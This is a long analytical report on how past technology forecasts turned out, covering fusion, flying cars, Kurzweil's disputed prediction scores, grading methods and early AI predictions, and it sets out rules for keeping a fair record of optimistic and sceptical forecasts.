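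Physicists at the US National Ignition Facility achieved that net-energy reaction in 2022 (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*). No other machine had matched it by August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). But "net energy" here counts only the energy that reached the fuel as input, and the lasers drew far more than that from the grid. No experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes, according to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026).

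Several companies have nevertheless given dates for selling fusion power. Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to feed the US grid in the early 2030s, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). Its demonstration reactor, SPARC, was about 80% complete in August, but *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that experts disagree about how soon a commercial plant could follow. In *The Big Questions Facing Nuclear Fusion Energy*, McCrone (2026) thinks reactors might run reliably within 10 to 20 years but asks whether they will ever compete with solar and wind on cost.

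| Event | Status in late 2026 | Forecasts that are still open |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction gives out more energy than it takes in | One machine has done it | CFS expects SPARC to be next |
| A facility produces more electricity than it uses | Nobody has done it | CFS expects this of its later ARC plant |
| A plant supplies customers | Nobody has done it | Helion by 2028; CFS in the early 2030s |
| Fusion competes on price with solar and wind | Nobody has done it | McCrone leaves the question open |

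A record should list the company forecasts in the right-hand column as open. The poor history of fusion forecasts may be a good reason to doubt them, but they should not be counted as failures before they come due. The claim that fusion will never power a grid is also open, because 71 years without a fusion power plant since Bhabha's forecast do not prove it. In a Kaplan-Meier estimate, all of this counts as one observation of a technology that has not arrived after at least 71 years.

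### Existence and adoption

Flying cars are the other stock example of failed optimism, but whether a forecast about them failed can depend on a single word. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) counts the forecast "flying cars will exist by 2010" as fulfilled, because developers had built some by then. The forecast "flying cars will be commonplace by 2010" failed.

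The distinction is sound, but it makes some forecasts too easy to fulfil. The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew a car with detachable wings in 1949, so anyone who later predicted only that flying cars would exist was already right. Mullins's researchers met the same problem in a 1964 RAND Corporation study, which forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misread the forecast, which seems likely, since experts rarely predict things that are already in use. When a forecast was already true when it was made, the forecaster probably meant something cheaper, better or more widespread.

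Whether a prediction has failed can depend on the threshold used, so a researcher can write down several thresholds before checking any outcome. For flying cars, these might be one working vehicle, a model that anyone can buy, and ownership by 10% of households. If the forecast's wording makes clear which threshold applies, the researcher uses that one. Otherwise the forecast is ambiguous, and the record should show its score at each threshold.

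Vague words also need fixed meanings. Mullins's rules define "most" as more than 50%, "significant" as more than 15%, "soon" as one to five years, and "on the market" as available to buy. They exclude forecasts that something "may" happen. Such definitions are somewhat arbitrary, but they stop a grader from judging one side more leniently than the other.

Some of the rules have surprising effects. Mullins treats "X years away" as a claim that the event will not happen sooner. By that rule, everyone who has said that fusion power is 30 years away was a sceptic, and those who said so more than 30 years ago were right. If the same sentence is read as a promise that fusion would arrive in 30 years, it is failed optimism. Mullins also converts any stated chance of 40% or less into a prediction that the event will not happen, so Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction would count as a failed denial. Recording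 the stated probability avoids this.

### Signed error and tolerance windows

Few forecasts are right to the exact year, so most scoring rules allow some tolerance. Mullins counts a forecast as successful if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a length of ten years, so it succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. It fails if the event comes in 1995, because that is too early. When the forecaster gave a range of dates, the forecast succeeds if the event falls within that range.

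This rule gives distant forecasts wider windows, with seven calendar years for a ten-year forecast and 19 for a 30-year forecast. Mullins estimated how often a blind guess would succeed by assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year guess then has a 7/59 (12%) chance of success, and a 30-year guess has a 19/59 (32%) chance. The average over forecast lengths from one to 36 years is 21%. It falls to 8% with a tolerance of 10% and rises to 60% with a tolerance of 100%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how wide the windows were.

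With this tolerance, a missed deadline can also count as a successful prediction. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. That is a five-year forecast with a margin of a year and a half, so a plant that started up in early 2029 would still be recorded as a success.

The signed error needs no pass mark, but an event that never happens has no date and so no signed error. For the ten technologies, the forecasts of "within 20 years" set year 20 as the deadline. At year 20, the three technologies that have arrived have signed errors of −15, −8 and 0 years. The average of about −8 years suggests that the forecasters were too pessimistic, even though seven of their ten forecasts have just failed.

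By year 60, four more technologies have arrived, 10, 18, 27 and 40 years late, and the average error has risen to about +10 years. The three still missing are at least 40 years late, so the average over all ten is at least 19 years. The median over all ten is 22.5 years, and it will stay there however late the last three are. A median that includes the missing cases is therefore safer than an average that leaves them out, provided that more than half of the events have happened.

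Mullins's averages have this gap. They cover only the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events happened, so the study's finding that forecasters erred equally in both directions leaves out 187 forecasts. Not all of those are failed optimism, since some predicted that things would stay as they were. Mullins also dropped 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years before calculating the averages. Nine of those events happened earlier than forecast, five of them before the forecast was even made, so the cut-off did not remove only optimistic errors. But it would have removed Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was 29 years too early.

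The wording rules affect the signed error too. Under Mullins's rules, a 2026 forecast that something will happen "by 2046" has the date 2046, while a forecast that it will happen "within 20 years" has the date 2036, the middle of the period. The two phrases mean the same thing to most people, but their signed errors would differ by ten years.

### The dispute over Kurzweil's score

Even with clear rules, graders can disagree about what happened. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published long lists of dated predictions, and estimates of how many came true range from 7% to 94%.

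The low figure comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the futurists on a Wikipedia list and found that every one with enough clear predictions to score had a poor record. Patrick Dixon did best, with 10%. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The well-known high figure comes from Kurzweil's own *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which grades 147 predictions for 2009 from his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which puts 86% in the first two groups. An earlier self-assessment, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces, was higher still, with 102 of 108 correct or essentially correct.

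Grades from independent volunteers fell in between. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the book's statements about 2009 into 172 predictions and had volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine assessors rated 42% true or weakly true, while a separate group recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia rated 30% that way. In a 2020 follow-up, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 and rated them less accurate than the 2009 predictions.

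| Grader | Predictions | Share rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 about 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 about 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 172 about 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 7% |

The 7% and the 86% are scores for different lists. Luu used a Wikipedia summary of Kurzweil's predictions, with dates from 1985 onward, because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited it to support the 86%. Luu notes that the summary left out some hits, such as computer chess, and some bad misses about life expectancy. Comparing the 86% with the volunteers' 42% and 30% is more informative, since all three scores concern the same book and the same year.

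Some of that gap comes from how people divide a text into predictions. Different people counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same book. One of Armstrong's assessors gave the example of two linked statements, marking false the one that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and true the one that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Splitting them gives Kurzweil one right out of two, although the interesting one was wrong. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because if one statement fails, three others that depend on it can be counted as failures too.

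Much of the rest comes from the difference between a technology existing and being widely adopted. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses, which stretches the meaning of "embedded" a long way. He also counted as true his prediction that some displays would project images directly onto the eye, because a few companies made them. That reading fits the prediction's wording, which did not say such displays would be common.

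Kurzweil also argued that the predictions referred to decades, so being a few years late was not an error. Yet in a 2017 interview with Fortune he claimed that 78% had been right "exactly to the year", which is not possible for predictions that named only a decade. Near misses add little to the score, which would still be 78% without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions.

Kurzweil fairly complains that some critics judge his predictions selectively. One listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the others, which a balanced record must avoid. But independent graders who went through the whole list still gave his predictions less than half the credit he gave them. People, including sceptics, should not grade their own predictions.

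### Agreement between graders

Honest graders can give the same predictions different scores depending on how strict they are. Luu scored nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 and gave him 4.5 out of 9 for the exact wording. Giving credit for being right about the general direction would have raised this to 7 or 8. Such differences do a lot of harm to a comparison of optimists with sceptics if one person grades the optimists and another grades the sceptics, but little if each grader treats both groups alike.

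At least two people should therefore grade every prediction separately, ideally without knowing who made it. Their raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two graders who call nearly everything false will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 80% of the predictions as failed and agree on 80% of all the predictions. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is therefore 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

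The 34 volunteers who graded Kurzweil's statements about 2019 agreed moderately well. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged false. Several of these described convincing virtual touch or three-dimensional phone calls. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing had become so widespread that a student without a computer was rarely at a disadvantage. Armstrong's readers suggested reasons for such disagreements, including vague wording and graders who had not heard of the latest products. Showing every grader the same evidence would deal with the second problem.

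The result also depends on how a researcher combines the grades. Of all the individual ratings of the 2019 statements, 12% were "true" and about half were "false". Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", and preferred that figure. But averaging pulls divided opinions toward the middle, and it also shrank the "false" group, to 32 of the 105. A record could include how many statements a majority of graders called true and how many divided the graders.

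Language models may make it easier to get a second opinion on whether a prediction failed. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a model extract and score predictions from an Isaac Asimov article that people at the research firm Arb had already graded. Arb gave 2 points for unambiguously right, 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss, and 0 for unambiguously wrong. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. This is encouraging, but Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on new texts could well be lower. Anyone using a model this way also needs to check whether it is harsher on bold optimism than on bold scepticism, or the reverse. Either would bias the count, and overall agreement with human graders might not reveal it.

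### Safe bets and hard predictions

The economist Bryan Caplan, who had reported winning all 23 of his bets, got the best score in Luu's study, 100%. Luu added Caplan, Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft from memory after the Wikipedia list had produced no accurate forecasters, so they are not a fair sample.

Caplan waits until somebody makes a rash prediction, then bets against it. This takes good judgement and some luck. In 2008, for instance, Caplan wagered that every large member of the European Union would still belong to it when 2020 began, and Britain left at the end of that January. But someone using this method will never forecast a major change until it is nearly certain. Predicting every day that no new technology will transform the world that day would produce an even better record, but it wouldn't help anyone work out when one might.

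A fairer measure compares each forecaster's successes with what informed people expected at the time. Suppose one forecaster makes 20 predictions that contemporaries thought 95% likely, and 19 come true. Another makes 20 that contemporaries thought 10% likely, and 6 come true. The first has the higher success rate, 95% against 30%, but did no better than contemporaries would have expected. They would have expected only 2 successes from the second, who had three times as many. The second forecaster's next prediction is still far from certain, since 14 of the 20 failed.

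Making bold predictions does not always excuse a poor score. Luu observes that Kurzweil's few correct predictions tended to be tame, such as the prediction that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019. But this is only an impression, because Luu did not sort the whole list by difficulty.

Estimates of how difficult a prediction was are unreliable when made afterwards. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked what the chance rate was, one answer was that there was no decent way to establish it. The 34 volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. That sounds trivial now, but some people in 1999 expected technology to abolish poverty. The baseline should come from documents of the period, such as surveys, betting odds or competing forecasts. A few hundred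 copies of Kurzweil's book with readers' notes from the time would have made an excellent baseline. One of Armstrong's readers remembered marking in the margins, as a high-school student, which predictions seemed right.

### What each entry should contain

Some predictions hold only under a condition, which the record has to include. Armstrong and Sotala call one kind a plan, a claim that people will reach a goal if they take a certain route. Their example is a proposal to create AI by running a scanned human brain as a computer simulation. Until somebody carries out the plan, the prediction is untested, and neither optimists nor sceptics can count it in their favour. Claims that something is impossible also need their own label. Mullins's data contain no negative forecasts, so they cannot show whether sceptics did better or worse than optimists.

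The table lists the fields that an entry needs, using Simon and Newell's chess forecast as the example.

| Field | What to record | The chess forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The exact words, their context, source and date | A computer will be world chess champion; a talk in 1957, in print in 1958 |
| Speaker | The name, and any group that shared the same assumptions | Simon and Newell, as one case |
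| Kind of claim | Optimism, scepticism, warning or reassurance | Capability optimism |
| Event | What has to happen, and how widely | A computer beats the reigning champion in a match |
| Deadline | A date or "none", with the rule for vague phrases | 1968 |
| Condition | Anything that has to be true first | The rules allow computers to compete |
| Confidence | A probability, or the words used | "Will", with no probability |
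| Baseline | What informed people expected at the time | Estimates from about 1958, if any survive |
| Status | Fulfilled, failed, open, untested or too vague, and the date of the check | Failed in 1968 |
| Signed error | The number of years, or a minimum if the event is still missing | 29 years |
| Evidence | Two independent sources for the outcome | Match records and newspaper reports |
| Grades | Each grader's separate score, and how much interpretation it took | Little, apart from the meaning of "champion" |

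Even in this simple case, the researcher had to decide what to enter in the event field. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but no computer has ever held the title, so a very literal grader could say that the prediction has still not come true. For warnings and reassurances, the record also needs to list the precautions people took, because they may be the only reason a harm did not occur. The researcher can fill in everything from the wording to the baseline before looking up the outcome.

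## How technology forecasts in general turned out

Since the 1970s a handful of researchers have scored large sets of old technology forecasts. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%, depending on which forecasts they chose and what they counted as success. Nearly all of these forecasts were claims that something would happen, so there is much better evidence about failed optimism than about failed scepticism.

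### Forecasts of change and of no change

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. It is the earliest of these counts and one of the few to include both forecasts of change and forecasts that things would stay as they were. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and the two kinds did not differ significantly in accuracy.

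Wise found that forecasts of no change did neither better nor worse than forecasts of change, although there may have been a difference too small for the sample to reveal. Forecasts of no change should have done worse if sceptics are usually wrong, as people infer from the Rutherford story, and better if enthusiasts are. But a forecast of no change is a milder claim than Rutherford's. Someone could expect most Americans to keep travelling by train without calling aeroplanes impossible. Giving credit for changes that were still under way also favoured forecasts of change.

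Forecasters with general technical knowledge made slightly better predictions at most, and knowledge of the particular field did not help. On this evidence, a prediction, whether optimistic or pessimistic, should not get much more weight because a specialist made it. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Warnings and reassurances about AI are predictions of effects, so they may be harder to get right than forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

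Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, describe a later study by Parente and Anderson-Parente that had equal numbers of positive and negative forecasts by design. It revisited 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981. Forecasters had expected nine to happen by 2011 and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The total does not show whether the positive or the negative forecasts did better.

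### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges graded all 100 on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45% received an average grade of at least "a good prediction", which meant that the innovation had materialised. Cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers received the highest grades. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining received some of the lowest.

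Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they said they would "probably agree" with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Each of the first 100 should therefore have had a chance above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also considers a more lenient reading, on which "great likelihood" meant something like 65% to 90%, but the 45% success rate is too low for that as well.

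The book has a third list, of ten "radical possibilities" that Kahn and Wiener did not expect by 2000 or perhaps ever. Albright's count leaves out these sceptical forecasts. Grading all the lists would have shown whether Kahn and Wiener were more accurate when they predicted that something would happen or when they predicted that it would not.

### Growth markets

Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* collects forecasts of the commercial success of new technologies, drawn from corporate studies, business magazines and *The Year 2000*. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's 1989 review of the book, only about 20% of such forecasts proved accurate. Video recorders and microwave ovens succeeded, but quadraphonic stereo and picture telephones failed, as did Goodyear's moving pavements, which were forecast in 1972 to become a $6 billion business in the 1980s.

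Schnaars blamed many of these failures on forecasters who were captivated by a technology and never asked whether its benefits were worth the price. But a forecast of a growth market is optimistic by definition, so the 20% figure cannot show whether people who expected a product to fail were better judges.

Some forecasts failed because the technology succeeded later than predicted. In 1968, when businesses were using about 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, an executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. Sales reached nearly 300,000 in 1987, after the machines had become faster and cheaper. AT&T's picture telephone failed commercially, but hundreds of millions of people now make video calls. A forecast that is 20 years early is about as bad as one that never comes true for a company deciding whether to invest, but the difference matters a lot to someone asking what a technology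 will eventually do.

### The Mullins count

Mullins produced the most detailed count. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, published between 1964 and 2000, that made forecasts at least ten years ahead. One turned out to repeat other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts, of which 761 were clear enough to check, and the team established what had happened for 435. About 35% of those succeeded, meaning the event happened within the allowed margin around the forecast date.

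| Method | Documents | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined | 1 | 7 | 100% |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 3 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 1 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 4 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 61 | 16% |
| Analysis of other sources | 1 | 8 | 13% |

By subject, forecasts about population did best, at 41%, followed by natural resources at 40%, technology at 37%, and energy and the environment at about 30%. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%, and this was the only clear difference between subjects.

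There are too few documents to tell whether the gap between trend analysis and expert opinion comes from the methods or from the particular reports. Almost all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. The results for quantitative trends also vary widely between documents. A NASA report scored 68%, a United Nations report on cities 43%, and a report by the UN's food agency 20%. The gap looks important for AI, where people often argue about whether to trust graphs or specialists.

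Mullins also concluded that every method beat the 21% expected from a blind guess, but the statistical test could not support this for expert opinion. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, and treated a failure to show this as evidence that the method was better. Trends, models and scenarios did beat 21% by a convincing margin, but expert opinion scored below it, by an amount that could be chance. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, wasn't persuaded by the guessing baseline. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he preferred to compare forecasts with a poll from the time or a simple extension of the existing trend, but neither is available for most old forecasts.

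### Whether forecasters were too early or too late

Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but the comparison covers only the 236 forecasts whose events happened. If the conclusion were true of long-term forecasts in general, it would be good evidence against the view that technology forecasters are usually too optimistic.

The average signed error for those 236 forecasts is about −1 year, so the events came slightly sooner than forecast. Many of the documents looked ahead to 2000 and the study dates from 2018, so an event forecast for 2000 that still hadn't happened was at least 18 years late. If 13 of the 187 forecasts left out were that late, including them would be enough to raise the average to zero. If the 12 outliers that Mullins removed were also restored, it would take about 25 such forecasts.

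Some of the 187 were plainly too optimistic. One set gave growth rates for poorer regions between 1980 and 2000:

| Region | Forecast annual growth | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5.4% to 7.3% | 2.3% |
| Near East | 8.7% to 9.0% | 4.2% |
| Far East | 5.6% to 6.8% | 5.3% |

All three forecasts were too high, but their errors cannot be expressed as years early or late, so the average signed error does not reflect them.

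The average error in the expert forecasts can mislead. After Mullins removed outliers, 58 forecasts remained. The events in 19 of them had happened, on average six years sooner than the experts expected, so by signed error the experts were pessimists. But the other two-thirds of the events had not happened. The experts were too cautious about some technologies but too hopeful about many more, and the average leaves out the second group.

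The comparison also excludes the roughly 325 forecasts that the team could not verify, as does the success rate. If all of them had failed, the overall rate would be 20%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63%. The true figure is probably somewhat below 35%, because it is easier to find the date of an event than to prove that something obscure never happened. This is a guess, however, and some forecasts could not be verified only because no agency had collected the right statistic.

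### Do longer forecasts do worse?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In Kott and Perconti's summary of the data, 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. Mullins, who co-wrote the 2013 study, later found no such decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

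The later study had no forecasts for less than ten years, so it could not test whether near forecasts are better than distant ones. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they still differ on distant forecasts, which were accurate 14% of the time in one and about 35% in the other. Both allowed a margin of 30%, so the scoring rule does not explain the difference. The subject matter does not explain it either, because the 2013 study covered only technology, and technology forecasts did slightly better than average in the later study.

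The choice of documents is a more likely explanation. Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for analytical rigour, but among those with at least ten checked forecasts, the success rate still ranged from 18% for the RAND study to 68% for the NASA report. A different small set of documents could easily have had a much lower average.

The studies' findings on expert forecasts also conflict. Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, even if the predicted dates were inaccurate. In Mullins's later sample, events forecast by experts were the least likely to do so, at 33%, compared with 50% to 69% for events forecast using trends, models and scenarios. The RAND study may explain this difference too.

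The 30% rule gives distant forecasts wider windows, so a flat success rate does not mean that distant dates were as precise as near ones.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the highest success rate. They searched publications from the 1990s for forecasts of what military technology would exist in 2020, and took 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. Each statement received at least four grades, and the average score was 0.76.

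Several of the rules made it easier for a forecast to succeed. A technology counted if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. This is much closer to "flying cars will exist" than to "flying cars will be commonplace". Forecasts also weren't penalised if the technology arrived early. One forecast from 1996 was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, although the US Air Force had received its first stealthy cruise missiles around 1990. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research goes well" into "will be available", which made some statements harder to fulfil.

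Lenient grading has helped other forecasters too. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right.

| Count | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or under way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | An average grade of "good" or better | About 45% |
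| Schnaars | Growth markets | The forecast proved accurate | About 20% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten years or more ahead | The same 30% rule | About 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

These six results are not all independent. Albright, Schnaars and Mullins all used forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and each count reflects the habits of a small group of professional forecasters, most of them American.

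None of the six rates accounts for important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not foresee. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did look for omissions. Only four of the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's Technology Review reached sales of more than $10 billion, while eight technologies the magazine had not picked also grew into large markets. An omission affects readers much as a sceptical forecast does, because they continue not to expect the technology. But it is not itself a sceptical forecast, since the editors may never have considered the technology.

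### Computing did better

Forecasts about computers were more accurate than others in several of the counts. In *The Year 2000*, about 80% of the forecast innovations in computing and communication came true in time, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for forecasts of technologies that gather or process information, against 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, and Schnaars treated computing as the one industry where dazzling forecasts kept coming true.

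Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume the trend would continue. That is plausible, but Albright proposed it after seeing the results, and Kott and Perconti consider the reasons for their own similar finding "far from obvious".

The 80% figure is not a good guide to every forecast about AI. The successful forecasts were mostly about equipment becoming cheaper and more widely used. Simon and Newell's failed chess forecast was also about computers, but it depended on programs that nobody yet knew how to write. In 1964, RAND's experts expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which Muehlhauser uses as an example of a forecast too vague to grade. The 80% figure probably applies to forecasts that extend a steady trend in computing power, but it may not apply to forecasts of what machines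 with that much power will be able to do.

### Solar power

Experts can also be too pessimistic for years on end. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist pointed out in 2024 that the world had passed this figure in 2016, a signed error of −14 years. By the end of 2024, capacity was roughly 2,000 gigawatts, about eight times the projection for 2030.

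Forecasters also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. In a 2022 paper in Joule, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how quickly solar power would become cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the kind of computer models that inform climate policy.

| | Fall in cost per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
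| Upper limit of all 2,905 projections | 6% | 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

All 2,905 projections were too pessimistic, but they amount to far fewer than 2,905 independent mistakes because the modellers shared data and assumptions. Many assumed that costs would soon approach a floor. They expected a slowdown in the kind of steady cost decline that Albright advised forecasters to look for.

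The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts. The main ones show what would happen under policies that governments have adopted or announced, and governments later did more for solar power than they had promised. This excuses only part of the error, because the agency repeatedly raised its projections and each time still showed yearly installations levelling off, which they did not do. Its view eventually changed, and in 2020 its head, Fatih Birol, called solar "the new king of the world's electricity markets".

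Under Mullins's rule, the 2009 projection would count as a failed forecast, because the event came in 2016, before the projected window of about 2024 to 2036. It would be listed as a failure alongside the forecast of moving pavements, which erred in the opposite direction. A low success rate therefore does not by itself show that forecasters were too optimistic.

Some earlier hopes for solar power were too high. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of US energy from solar power and other renewable sources, such as hydropower and wood, by 2000. The actual share was about 6%. Carter's figure was a target rather than a forecast, but anyone who relied on it would have expected far too much, whereas the IEA's later projections for solar power were too low.

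## How public predictions about AI by named people turned out

One of the forecasts most often quoted against AI optimists is Herbert Simon's, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources, dates it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985. The forecast failed on either date, because machines could still do only a small part of human work.

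The surrounding passage shows that Simon did not expect mass unemployment. He thought people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, and would be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations. That prediction held up well. Muehlhauser even doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, which can do roughly everything a human mind can. But Simon's sentence about what machines would be capable of has a plain meaning, and it belongs in the record as one failed case of capability optimism.

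Other founders of the field were just as hopeful. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved about 15 years later. Even the late end of each range he gave passed without such a machine.

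The most extreme quotation of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky immediately denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher interviewed by the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotes were "imaginary or completely out of context". The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Minsky later recalled having expected intelligent machines in "four to four hundred years", but this is also uncertain, because Muehlhauser found no trace of that estimate before the late 1970s.

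Muehlhauser concludes that the hype about AI, which peaked between 1956 and 1973, was real but that people commonly exaggerate it. Many contemporaries were unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, the AI pioneer John McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who claimed no expertise in computers, did not change his mind. He asked "how long do we have to wait?" when Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person.

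### The expert-systems boom

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and they became wary of predicting it. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men made their predictions by extrapolating trends in computing power.

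The AI boom of the early 1980s centred on *expert systems*, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. Within a few years many of the new companies had failed, and the Japanese project ended without producing anything close to human intelligence.

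People sometimes count this boom as a second failed prediction of human-level AI. Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly a belief in the commercial prospects of narrow programs, which would put it with Schnaars's growth-market forecasts. Senior researchers also warned against it at the time. On a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott said that expectations might be too high and that this could "eventually result in disaster". He urged colleagues to prevent an "AI winter", but one followed. Also in 1984, Minsky was among those who told Fortune magazine that the new systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques. His scepticism proved right, but his optimistic prediction in 1967 had failed, so a count should classify statements rather than people.

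### A database of dates for human-level AI

The largest collection of these forecasts began with a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter for the Singularity Institute, a group worried about the dangers of advanced AI. They found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. They took the middle of any range, and when a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, they used that date unchanged.

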